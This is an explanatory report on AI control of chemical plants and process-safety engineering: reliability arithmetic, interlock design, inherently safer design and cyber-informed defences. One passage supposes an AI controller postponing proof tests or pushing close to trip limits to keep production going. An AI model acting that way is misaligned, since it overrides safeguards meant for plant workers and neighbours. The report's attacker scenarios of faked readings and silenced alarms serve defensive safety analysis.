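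After a maintenance shutdown, a revised version ran for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa reports that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to hold the liquid level in this column, not the steam use of the whole plant. By 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems caused by the model.

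Yokogawa argues that this makes the plant safer because operators have less work and fewer chances to make errors. That is plausible for a task repeated every 15 minutes, but the published results cover product quality, stability and energy, not errors or near misses. The plant also faces a problem like the one Bainbridge described. If the AI fails, people have to run the column as they did before 2022, and each year fewer people have had that practice.

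### AI agents at Ruwais

Keeping a column steady is routine work, but Honeywell has tried to automate part of the response to abnormal situations, which is closer to the work critics want people to keep doing. Honeywell and Borouge, which makes plastics at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, announced their joint project in June 2025 as a step towards the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025).

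Borouge reported in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept in live production. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the results indicated that the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These figures are projections, and Borouge has not yet decided how widely to use the technology.

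Honeywell introduced the product behind the trial, Experion Cognition, on 9 June 2026. Its AI agents detect a developing abnormality and either recommend a response or act on the operator's behalf. Honeywell (2026) says that in several pilots the system made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. In the reactor described earlier, that would be enough time to stop the feed before much unreacted material built up. The early warning would have helped much less at Dalton, where the whole charge was already in the vessel.

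Honeywell gives no figures for false or missed predictions, which an operator would need as well as the average warning time. People would soon learn to ignore a system that predicts ten upsets for every real one, and a system that misses the rare and dangerous upset could still have a good average warning time. Honeywell also does not specify which actions need an operator's approval or which equipment the agents cannot control.

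Operators still run the Ruwais plant, but Honeywell expects each one to take on a wider range of responsibilities as the agents handle more of the abnormal situations. It also expects less experienced operators to run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, which it presents as an answer to a shortage of skilled staff. A new operator would have expert help at any hour if the agents work well, but if they fail during an emergency, that operator would have more equipment to look after than the veteran did and less experience to draw on.

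Other companies give AI less authority. Evonik, a German chemical company, uses AI at Marl and Antwerp to advise the operators of plants that produce 1-butene, another chemical that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar compounds. Engineers trained the AI on simulations of more than a million operating conditions so it can recommend efficient settings within seconds, but the operator makes the decision. In the first applications, the plants used about 6% less steam per unit of product. Part of the saving comes from running with smaller margins. The margins Evonik describes protect product quality, unlike the furnace margin in Sutton's example.

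The Yokkaichi and Ruwais results come from companies that sell the technology and from their customers, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the ENEOS project. Evonik reported its own figures, for a system it both developed and uses. The three projects cover one distillation column, a control-room trial and an advisory system, all supervised by people, so none shows a whole plant running without them. The ENEOS project does show that AI can take over a demanding routine task for years when conventional safeguards surround it, but the 840-hour trial was far too short to show how the AI would behave in a rare emergency.

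### Workers and neighbours

Automation can make a plant safer for its workers and more dangerous for the people who live nearby. Suppose a staffed plant has one major release every thousand years, which kills five workers and two neighbours. The company then removes the staff, and releases become twice as frequent because nobody is there to catch certain faults. Over a thousand years, releases now kill four neighbours and, leaving maintenance visits aside, no workers. Total deaths have fallen from seven to four, but the risk to the neighbours has doubled. If each release killed 50 neighbours instead of two, the total would rise from 55 to 100.

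This part of the argument cannot be tested on wellhead platforms, because hardly anyone lives near them and their designers can accept losses that would be intolerable beside a town. Most of the simpler platforms in Ramboll's survey have no fixed fire-water system. Visiting crews fight small fires with hand-held extinguishers and leave if a fire is large, which is reasonable when everyone at risk can escape by boat. At a chemical works, the equipment that contains a fire or absorbs a toxic gas also protects people outside the fence, so the absence of staff does not justify leaving it out.

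The choice of risk measure can make a plant look safer when it isn't. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person will be killed in a year, while societal risk describes how often accidents kill a given number of people or more. A company can lower each technician's individual risk by sharing the same visits among more technicians, even though the expected number of deaths stays the same. *Assessment of risk tolerance for future autonomous offshore installations* (2021) concludes that no applicable limits on tolerable risk exist for unmanned facilities and that the limits for staffed ones are unsuitable. Its case study uses the risk to personnel to compare three levels of safety equipment on an imaginary platform. An unstaffed chemical plant would score well on that measure even if it had become more dangerous to people living nearby.

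## The case for protection independent of whatever runs the plant

Process-safety engineers assume that whatever controls a plant will sometimes be wrong, and they design the plant to stay safe when that happens. They worry less about whether people or software make fewer mistakes. A reactor that loses its cooling heats up at the same rate whether a tired operator, a programming error or an AI closed the water valve.

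In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026), Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, applies this principle to AI. He argues that the risk comes from the AI's authority to change things in the plant, and that even a very capable AI adds little risk if it can change nothing. He would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, as long as its authority is bounded, monitored, validated and overridable. He would not let it modify shutdown logic, change trip settings (the limits at which interlocks act), suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

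Under this rule, an AI running the imagined reactor could set the feed rate and the flow of cooling water. If production were highest at 79 °C, the interlock at 80 °C would keep stopping the reactor, and the AI could not raise the limit to 85 °C to prevent the shutdowns. ENEOS followed much the same rule at Yokkaichi, where the AI controlled two valves but not the interlocks.

Koelemij gives two reasons for not relying on a well-behaved AI. The AI acts on a digital picture of the process, which may be out of date, incomplete or falsified, so a logical decision can still be dangerous. A successful test is also weak evidence of how the AI will behave next year, when the data, the plant or the model version may have changed. Training and output filters make bad decisions less likely, but they leave the AI with whatever access the company gave it. He therefore wants protection to be deterministic,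 so that the same readings always produce the same action. Some researchers are less strict, and a seminar abstract from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, covers possible uses of AI inside safety instrumented systems, though it adds that many challenges remain.

The principle leaves open whether a plant needs people. A supporter of automation could argue that if the protection works whatever the controller does, an unstaffed plant can be as safe as a staffed one. A critic could reply that an AI can be overridden only if someone is there to do it. Koelemij argues from principle and gives no failure rates, but engineers have methods for estimating them.

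### Sensor, logic and valve

A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic solver and final elements. In the reactor, the sensor is a thermometer, separate from the one the control system uses. The logic solver is a small computer that cuts the signal to the valves if the reading is above 80 °C. The final elements are the valve that shuts off the feed and the valve that admits cooling water. The interlock needs every part to work, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly the sum of the probabilities for the parts, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

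Designers try to make the valves fail-safe. Compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, and the logic solver keeps the air supply on with an electric current. If the solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. The valve also closes if the power fails, a cable breaks or the air supply is lost. The spring on the cooling-water valve works the other way, so that valve opens. Many faults therefore stop production without endangering anyone. However, a spring cannot free a seized valve, and an open water valve does not help if the cooling pump has no power.

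The main standard for these systems in the process industry is IEC 61511. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition, which IEC (2016) later revised. Manufacturers of safety equipment follow a parent standard, IEC 61508, and The 61508 Association expects a new edition of it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). If a part does not move to its safe state when the power fails, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires a backup supply, such as a battery, and a way to detect the power loss.

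Two other requirements assume that somebody is present, unless the plant's own safety specification makes an exception. The valves must have a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the logic solver, and after a shutdown the plant must stay in its safe state until it is reset. In a fully automated plant nobody would press the button, and the designers would have to decide what may reset the plant. An AI with that ability could restart the reactor with the cooling still broken, so a company following Koelemij's rule would probably have to prevent the AI from performing resets too.

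### How far apart the two systems are

IEC 61511 lets a company build its control system to ordinary standards on one condition. The control system must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. The two may exchange information. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for companies buying such equipment, describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
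|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; often different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the computer that engineers use to program both |
| Common | The same logic solver |

The association described air gaps as a legacy concept, integrated systems as increasingly widespread, and common logic solvers as still rare. ABB, which sells a combined system, says modern equipment can keep the functions separate internally, but acknowledges that suppliers disagree.

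Companies change control systems far more often than safety systems, which is one reason to keep the two separate. If they share a logic solver, any change to the control program might also affect the interlock. This would matter more with an AI controller that engineers retrain every few months. A shared programming computer is another weak point, because anyone or anything with full access to it could alter both systems. The association notes that such computers normally have access protection for the safety program, and that cyber risk grows with integration.

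The standard similarly allows a company to share an individual device between the control system and the interlock only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. If the two share a thermometer that sticks at a low reading, the control system may cut the cooling while the interlock does nothing.

Two numerical limits stop companies from relying too heavily on an ordinary control system. An assessor may not assume that the system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. An assessor who counts it as a protection layer must assume that it reduces the risk by less than a factor of ten. Guidance from Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, applies the failure-rate limit even where a plant's own records suggest a lower rate, because small changes to a control system may get less scrutiny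 than changes to a safety system.

The same limit would apply to an AI controller with a good record, because a few years of operation can't prove a failure rate as low as the limit allows a company to claim. The Yokkaichi AI has run for a little over four years, or roughly 35,000 hours. If a system has no dangerous failures in that time, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below three per 35,000 hours, or about one every 16 months. Showing a rate below one per 100,000 hours with the same confidence would take 34 years without a dangerous failure, with the software unchanged throughout. A company could still claim a better rate than the limit in its safety case, but HSE would then regard the control system as safety-related, and the company would have to justify the claim.

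### Hidden faults and the time between tests

Engineers write λ for the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a proof test or an emergency, and T for the time between proof tests. The rate λ excludes faults that the equipment detects and reports itself.

Just after a test, the interlock is known to work. The probability that it has failed then grows with time, and after *t* hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and the next test brings it back to zero. An emergency could come at any point in the interval, so the figure that matters is the average:

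PFD ≈ λT/2

Take an interlock whose sensor, logic solver and valve together have 2 × 10⁻⁶ hidden failures an hour. This is one failure in 57 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), its PFD is about 0.009. With a test every five years, it is about 0.044. The standard groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
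| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The same equipment therefore meets SIL 2 if it is tested every year, but only SIL 1 if it is tested every five years. SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under the standard, companies are to avoid needing it where they reasonably can, and to consider making the process inherently safer or adding another layer of protection.

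The PFD is also the share of time the plant runs without a working interlock. A value of 0.009 means about three days a year on average, and 0.044 means 16 days, but nobody knows which days. Lundteigen and Rausand use the same failure rate to show why testing is worth the trouble even though most tests find nothing. A technician who tests one such device every year will wait more than 50 years, on average, to find it broken, but a site with 25 of them can expect to find a broken one about every two years.

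The rarely visited platforms described by Ramboll might go two years between visits. Under the formula, that would double the PFD of an interlock that technicians had tested yearly, and the owner would need equipment that fails half as often to keep the original PFD.

Repairs can matter even more than tests. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a safety function has two channels, each with one hidden failure per million hours. If technicians test it yearly, hidden failures add about 0.00003 to its PFD. If a repair takes a month and the plant keeps running with both channels disconnected, the repairs add about 0.0015, more than fifty times as much. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to state a feasible repair time that allows for travel and spare parts. If an interlock's only channel fails, the company must stop the process or reduce the risk by as much in other ways until the repair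 is complete. A staffed plant might be able to use extra operators for part of that reduction, but an unstaffed one would probably have to stop.

Testing cannot find every fault. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which passes each test and still misses the fire. An interlock with its limit wrongly set at 180 °C would also pass if the technician checked only that it acts at 180 °C. The PDS method adds a fixed probability for such faults, and more frequent tests do not reduce it.

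### When a second channel fails with the first

The obvious way to improve an interlock is to add a second one. If either of two thermometers can shut the reactor down, both must fail before the protection is lost, but a false high reading from either stops production. If shutdown requires a high reading from both, false shutdowns become rare, but one stuck thermometer disables the interlock, so the interlock's PFD is double that of a single channel.

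The usual compromise is the two-out-of-three voting described earlier, in which one faulty thermometer can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Its PFD is (λT)², compared with (λT)²/3 for two channels when either can trigger a shutdown. With the failure rate and yearly tests used above, an interlock with two complete channels would have a PFD of about 0.0001 if all failures were independent, less than one-eightieth of the PFD for one channel.

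Failures are not all independent. Technicians may calibrate both thermometers wrongly on the same morning, or the same corrosive vapour may attack both valves. Engineers represent this with a factor β, the share of a channel's failures that come from a common cause and disable all the channels together. For two channels, the formula becomes:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The last term treats the common cause as a single extra component with no backup, and it is usually the largest. The value of β therefore matters more than the number of channels. Until recently, the oil and gas industry took β mainly from expert judgement and data from the nuclear industry.

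For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, discussed the failures with staff and sorted them into independent and common-cause failures. They proposed a β (the share of failures that have a common cause) of 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for instruments that measure temperature, pressure, level and flow. A standard data handbook had given 5% and 6%. Across all the equipment groups, the new values were between 11% and 20%, compared with 5% to 7% before. The installations varied a great deal, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. SINTEF (2021) has since updated the handbook's values with more field data.

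The difference is large enough to change an interlock's SIL. The table uses the formula above, and its equivalent for two-out-of-three voting, with 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour and yearly tests:

| Arrangement | No common cause | β = 5% | β = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |

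With a common-cause fraction of 5%, two channels reach SIL 3. At 12%, they stay in SIL 2, and the second channel improves the PFD eightfold instead of 80-fold. In this model, adding a third, fourth or fifth identical channel would not achieve SIL 3, because the common-cause term alone is 0.00105, above the SIL 3 limit of 0.001.

That is somewhat too pessimistic, since a fault that disables two channels will not always disable a third. SINTEF's method halves the common-cause term when any one of three channels can act. It doubles the term for two-out-of-three voting, because a shared fault can defeat the system by disabling only two channels. This doubling brings the PFD in the last cell of the table to about 0.0023.

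Technicians can reduce the overlap by testing the channels at different times. Two channels tested on the same day are both most likely to have failed just before the next test. Testing one of them halfway through the other's interval lowers the independent part of the PFD by 38%, according to *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. When β is 12%, however, the independent part is so small that staggering the tests lowers the total PFD by less than 3%. Having different technicians test the channels on separate visits might help more, because one person would be less likely to repeat a mistake on both.

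Diversity among safeguards makes common-cause failures less likely. A relief valve shares no thermometer, program or power supply with the interlock, so few faults can disable both. IEC 61511 calls for designers to look for exceptions, and gives the example of process material that plugs both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors. Separating an AI controller from a conventional interlock is useful because the two are also very different. A second copy of the same AI would add much less protection, since both copies would probably make the same mistake on the same data. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* similarly warns that, in conventional control systems, a standby controller kept ready to take over is not redundancy.

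### The reactor, one layer at a time

Engineers combine these probabilities in a layer of protection analysis. They take one event that could start an accident, estimate how often it happens, and multiply that frequency by each independent layer's probability of failure.

For the reactor, suppose the cooling fails 0.1 times a year, which is close to the best figure the standard allows for an ordinary control system. The operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten, in line with the limit on credit for an alarm that comes through the control system. The interlock fails one time in a hundred, slightly worse than the single channel with yearly tests. The relief valve also fails one time in a hundred. The vessel bursts only if all of them fail:

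| | With an operator | Operator removed | Operator removed, better interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator's PFD | 0.1 | – | – |
| Interlock's PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Relief valve's PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Burst vessels per year | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

Removing the operator makes the accident ten times as frequent, from once in a million years to once in 100,000. To restore the original frequency, the interlock has to be ten times less likely to fail when needed, which puts it at the threshold of SIL 3.

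A single channel could reach 0.001 only if technicians tested it every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. Two channels tested yearly would reach it easily at the old β of 5%, but at 12% they narrowly miss it. With tests every six months, they reach about 0.0005. The company can therefore replace the operator in this calculation, but it has to buy a second set of sensors, logic and valves and send technicians twice as often. The saving in the control room is partly offset by extra work at the reactor, which is where most of the Norwegian leaks began.

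The company's duty to restore the original figure depends on how many people the accident could kill. Under the British fuel-storage guidance, a scenario that could kill two to ten people is broadly acceptable if its likelihood is below one in a million a year. Between that and one in 10,000 a year, the company has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For 11 to 50 deaths, the broadly acceptable limit is ten times lower. These limits apply to a single scenario, so a plant with 200 scenarios, each at one in a million a year, would have a major accident about every 5,000 years on average.

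The table also assumes that operators never cause the cooling to fail. Someone who has just shut the wrong valve may misread the alarm that follows, and the fuel-storage guidance warns against giving operators credit for catching the consequences of their own mistakes. If operators cause a share *h* of the cooling failures, catch none of those, and catch nine in ten of the rest, there are 0.1 × [0.1(1 − *h*) + *h*] demands on the interlock a year with operators and 0.1 × (1 − *h*) without them. The two rates are equal when *h* is 9/19, or about 47%.

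If operators cause more than about half the cooling failures, the plant is safer without them, even with the old interlock. If they cause a fifth, the plant is nearly three times safer with operators than without. These estimates exclude any new failures caused by the software that replaces them, so the true break-even share would be higher.

A regulator might not have accepted the one-in-ten failure probability assumed for the operator. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that a valid layer has to detect the problem, work out what to do and do it. When British companies claimed credit for operators, HSE rejected the claim if the operator relied on the control system's sensor and alarm display, used a valve that belonged to another layer, or had other demands on their time. Many control-room operators would be ruled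 out on at least one of these grounds, since they run the process and respond to its alarms at the same desk. Chambers also asks how a company can know that an operator stays as reliable as the assessor first estimated. Companies can proof-test a valve, but the closest equivalent for a person is an emergency exercise.

Some companies give operators no credit in their risk calculations, according to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011). Their plants therefore already need a more reliable interlock, and removing the operator would not change the calculated risk. This is probably the strongest support that the independent-protection view gives to full automation. But it applies only to the faults included in the calculation, and critics of automation worry mainly about those left out.

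### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. In the first column of the table, the chance that the operator, the interlock and the relief valve all fail is one in 100,000. Suppose that in one of every thousand cooling failures, a shared fault disables all three layers, such as a sticky by-product that coats the thermometers and blocks the relief valve. The vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times more often than the table shows, and making the interlock ten times more reliable would hardly change that. The shared fault would be negligible only if it occurred in far fewer than one in 100,000 cooling failures, and no plant has had enough cooling failures to show that directly.

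The simplest form of the analysis gives no separate credit to layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator. A more detailed form accepts "sufficient" independence if engineers have examined each way the parts could fail together. Chambers warns that the method is poorly suited to complex systems with many dependencies between layers. An AI that reads every instrument in the plant, sets the operating targets and schedules maintenance could create such dependencies even if it has no control over the interlocks. For example, if it postponed a proof test to keep production going, it would raise the PFD of every safeguard the test covers.

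The calculation also includes only the causes that somebody listed. The fuel-storage guidance reports that an HSE review of a sample of these analyses found the lists incomplete, so the companies may have underestimated how often their safeguards would have to act. Critics make the same point about faults that designers cannot foresee.

Independent protection is a partial answer to unforeseen faults. An interlock that stops the feed at 80 °C responds to the temperature, whatever the cause. It would protect the plant after a pump failure, a bad command from an AI or a fault nobody had imagined, provided that the fault shows up as a rise in temperature and stopping the feed is enough. Unlike an operator, the interlock does not have to recognise a strange situation before dealing with it. The protection fails when the designers have misunderstood the process itself, as they had at Dalton.

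The controller also affects how often the interlock has to work, as in the example of Sutton's optimiser. A tenfold rise in demands on the reactor's interlock would make a burst vessel ten times as frequent, the same effect as dismissing the operator. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend using PFD only where demands come less than once a year, so an AI that triggered the interlock every few weeks would take the plant outside the conditions the engineers' calculation assumed. To prevent this, Koelemij's rule should also limit how close to a trip setting the AI may operate and how many trips the company will tolerate before it removes the AI from control.

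Even a carefully calculated figure is less certain than its decimal places suggest. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, caution that the results are not true values, and that poor assumptions can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic ones. They recommend using the figures to compare designs and to follow trends during operation. Comparing staffed and unstaffed versions of the same reactor is a reasonable use, since an error in the relief valve's failure rate affects both equally. The comparison is still sensitive to an error in the operator's one-in-ten figure, which is the least certain number in the table.

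## The case for removing the hazard, or the software, from the last barrier

The interlock in the reactor calculation fails by chance once in a hundred demands, but it fails on every demand if an intruder has rewritten its program. Some engineers therefore think a programmable interlock is not good enough as the last barrier against a large hazard. They would first shrink the hazard so that limited harm results even if every safeguard fails. Where that is impossible, they want at least one barrier that has no software and takes no commands from a network.

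### Kletz and the four moves

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Dennis Hendershot, who describes it in CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, quotes Kletz's complaint that designers gave no conscious thought to how much hazardous material a plant held. They accepted whatever quantity the design called for and then added equipment to control it. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether the plant needed so much of the material, or needed it at all. His approach became known as inherently safer design, and engineers now divide it into four moves:

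| Move | Meaning | Example in the imagined reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Hold less hazardous material | Replace the large batch vessel with a small one that runs continuously |
| Substitute | Use a less hazardous material or reaction | Choose ingredients that form no toxic gas when they overheat |
| Moderate | Use milder conditions | Dilute the ingredients with a solvent that absorbs heat |
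| Simplify | Remove unnecessary complexity | Take out a pipe that could load everything at once |

An intruder cannot undo these changes through software. If the vessel holds 50 litres, someone who controls every computer in the plant can still release only 50 litres from it.

Each move can also introduce a new hazard. The solvent in the table might be flammable, for example. Hendershot therefore argues that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that designers have to consider every hazard. Kletz did not want to ban large stocks. He expected that alternative processes would often prove impossible. Petrol, for instance, is useful because it burns. He thought good design and operation could keep the remaining stocks under control.

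Hoff (2023), in *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects*, quotes a second maxim of Kletz's, "People who aren't there can't be killed." Supporters of unstaffed plants could cite it too, but removing staff without reducing the stock of hazardous material protects only the staff. A smaller stock also protects the neighbours.

### Cutting the stock at Institute

Kletz's argument gained force in 1984, when methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, escaped from a tank at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. The plant made MIC only to convert it into another chemical. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, storing MIC was convenient but not essential, and if the plant had used it as it was produced, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe.

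Union Carbide, which had developed the process, also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports that the maximum stock there fell from about 450 tonnes at its peak to 90 tonnes by 2008. Most of that reduction followed demand. Yearly production had dropped from over 40 million pounds to about 10 million, so the maximum stock, which had once covered nine days of average production, still covered seven.

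In 2009 Bayer CropScience, which by then owned the plant, announced a larger cut. It would store at most 18 tonnes, 80% below the previous limit and 96% below the peak. That was little more than a day's production at the rate planned for 2010. In 2008 an explosion had killed two employees in a unit near an above-ground tank that normally held up to 17 tonnes of MIC. The $25 million reduction programme eliminated that tank and the 2,500-foot pipe that supplied it. Neighbours nevertheless won an injunction against restarting MIC production, and Bayer abandoned production in March 2011, as the National Research Council recounts.

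DuPont had gone further at La Porte, Texas. After Bhopal, restrictions on transporting MIC cut off its supply from Institute, so the company developed a process that makes MIC as a gas and uses it almost at once. Only a few pounds are in the equipment at any time.

### Barriers with no program to change

If the hazard cannot be removed, a plant can still have barriers that an intruder cannot reprogram. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) lists several, including pressure relief devices, check valves (which let fluid flow in only one direction) and mechanical overspeed trips. Many of these devices were in use long before computers. Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis, thinks such devices are the reason cyberattacks rarely damage process plants.

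The relief valve and the bursting disc respond to pressure alone. A mechanical overspeed trip on a turbine responds to speed in a similarly direct way. A spring holds a small weight inside the shaft, and if the shaft spins too fast, the weight swings outwards and knocks a lever that shuts off the steam. Someone has to adjust the spring to change the trip speed.

A hardwired relay interlock does the same job as a programmable one, but with switches and wires. Many industrial sensors transmit their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps stands for 0 °C and 20 for 200 °C, the reactor's limit of 80 °C corresponds to 10.4 milliamps. An analogue relay can cut the power to the feed valve when the current reaches that level, and a spring then closes the valve. An intruder on the network cannot raise the limit, because a technician sets it on the relay itself.

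An even simpler device is a flow-limiting orifice, a metal plate with a hole in it, fixed inside a pipe. Engineers could size the hole in the reactor's feed pipe so that, even with the valve wide open, the ingredient enters no faster than the jacket can remove the heat. This would defeat an intruder who opened the feed valve fully, but not one who also shut off the cooling water.

One-way data links protect the network instead of a single vessel. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so readings can leave but commands cannot enter. The link does not protect against an infected laptop that a technician carries into the plant. People elsewhere could use the link to monitor the plant but not to intervene. A company that ran its plant with AI behind such a link would have to send someone to install each new version of the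 model.

Devices without software can also be faulty. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists undersized devices, wrong set pressures and missing devices among the common deficiencies in pressure relief. The disc at Seveso was set for the wrong purpose, which would have been just as dangerous in a plant that hackers could not reach.

Some companies are also replacing relief valves with instruments. Henry, in *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*, explains that the American pressure-vessel code now lets owners protect a vessel through the design of the whole system instead of with a relief device. The engineering consultancy E2G, in *Applying High Integrity Pressure Protection Systems (HIPPS) in Petrochemical Plants*, argues that relief valves and the flares that burn off their gas take up space and harm the environment. An instrumented system avoids both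 problems, but if it is programmable, hackers might be able to reach it, which they cannot do with a relief valve.

### Finding the scenarios that need them

A large plant may have hundreds of accident scenarios, and adding a mechanical barrier for each would be impractical. Two methods help engineers decide where to add these barriers.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, developed cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers limit the physical damage an attacker could do after breaking in. The lab's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* contrasts cybersecurity measures, which defend the digital layer, with engineered controls, which act on the physical process and the control algorithm.

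Lampe, Ohrt and Smith (2025), in *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, set out four steps. Applied to the reactor, they would go as follows:

1. Engineers define what the system is for and which functions it needs. The reactor has to make its product without exceeding 80 °C.
2. They list the digital values it uses, such as the temperature reading, the 80 °C limit and the command to the water valve, and describe the order in which the equipment uses them.
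3. For each step in that order, they work out what would happen if an attacker blocked a value, falsified it or changed the calculation. A false reading of 60 °C, for example, would keep the interlock from acting.
4. They choose ways to prevent the attack or limit its effect.

Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe three kinds of engineered control for the last step. Engineers can replace digital logic with a physical mechanism, combine the two so that either can act, or add a physical check that backs up a digital limit. In the reactor, a relay set at 85 °C would back up the programmable interlock at 80 °C. Lampe and Gold also want engineers to remove digital features that nobody needs. For instance, a plant could buy a motor drive that technicians configure with small switches on its casing instead of through software.

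Their recommendations for alarms beside the equipment, controls that can be switched to manual, and regular practice in using them assume that people are present. A fully automated plant could not use any of these in an emergency, so it would depend more on the physical mechanisms.

The other method, the security review of a hazard study, starts from work most plants have already done. In a hazard study, a team goes through the process section by section, asks what could cause deviations such as high pressure or reverse flow, and lists the safeguards against each. In Marszal's review, the reviewer then asks of each scenario whether someone who controlled the plant's computers could both cause the deviation and disable every safeguard against it. If that person could not cause it, or could not disable one of the safeguards, the reviewer moves on to the next scenario.

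Marszal applies the review to a reactor in which hydrogen removes impurities from a chemical feed. The reaction gives off heat, and cool hydrogen injected between the catalyst layers keeps the temperature down. An intruder could close the hydrogen valve, freeze the operators' screens on the last normal reading, silence both alarms and stop the programmable interlock from responding. The reactor would get hotter until the metal failed.

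In Marszal's example, the company's response depends on how many people the accident could kill. If a fire might kill one person, the company protects its control system to security level 2, on a scale from 1 to 4 in the IEC/ISA 62443 standard. These levels are sets of security requirements and, unlike SILs, do not correspond to a probability of failure. If a toxic cloud might kill several people outside the fence, the company would need level 4, which is meant to withstand highly motivated attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. Marszal thinks most plants could not reach level 4 without difficult and expensive changes.

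No relief valve can stop this reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. Marszal therefore adds an analogue "mimic" of the interlock. A second temperature sensor in the same housing feeds a relay that can cut power to the existing shut-off valve whatever the computer does. With the mimic in place, the scenario no longer requires any particular security level.

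The mimic protects against hacking more than against wear. It shares the shut-off valve with the programmable interlock, so an ordinary layer of protection analysis would not count it as a fully independent layer.

Standards bodies are adopting this kind of review. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment of safety instrumented systems. The alliance also cites a technical report from ISA, an automation engineers' society, on finding scenarios in which the cause and all the barriers are "hackable".

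The review can only examine scenarios that the original study kept. Wright, Everett and colleagues point out in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (2025) that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent failures, because these would rarely coincide by chance. An attacker can cause them together on purpose. A team applying Marszal's method thoroughly would therefore have to revisit the scenarios that the original study rejected as too unlikely.

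### The reactor under attack

Marszal's review of the imagined reactor would end quickly, because an intruder could close the cooling-water valve, falsify the alarm and disable the interlock, but could not reach the relief valve. The layer-by-layer calculation gives a less reassuring result.

Suppose an intrusion that reaches both the control system and the interlock happens 0.01 times a year, or once a century. This rate is an assumption. Wright and colleagues warn that probabilities for cyberattacks may be misleading or unknowable, and they recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach. The interlock's PFD therefore becomes 1, however reliable it is in normal service. The first column below repeats the earlier case of a reactor with no operator and a better interlock:

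| | Chance failure | Attack | Attack, with hardwired relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling failures or intrusions per year | 0.1 | 0.01 (assumed) | 0.01 (assumed) |
| Programmable interlock's PFD | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardwired relay interlock's PFD | – | – | 0.01 |
| Relief valve's PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Burst vessels per year | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

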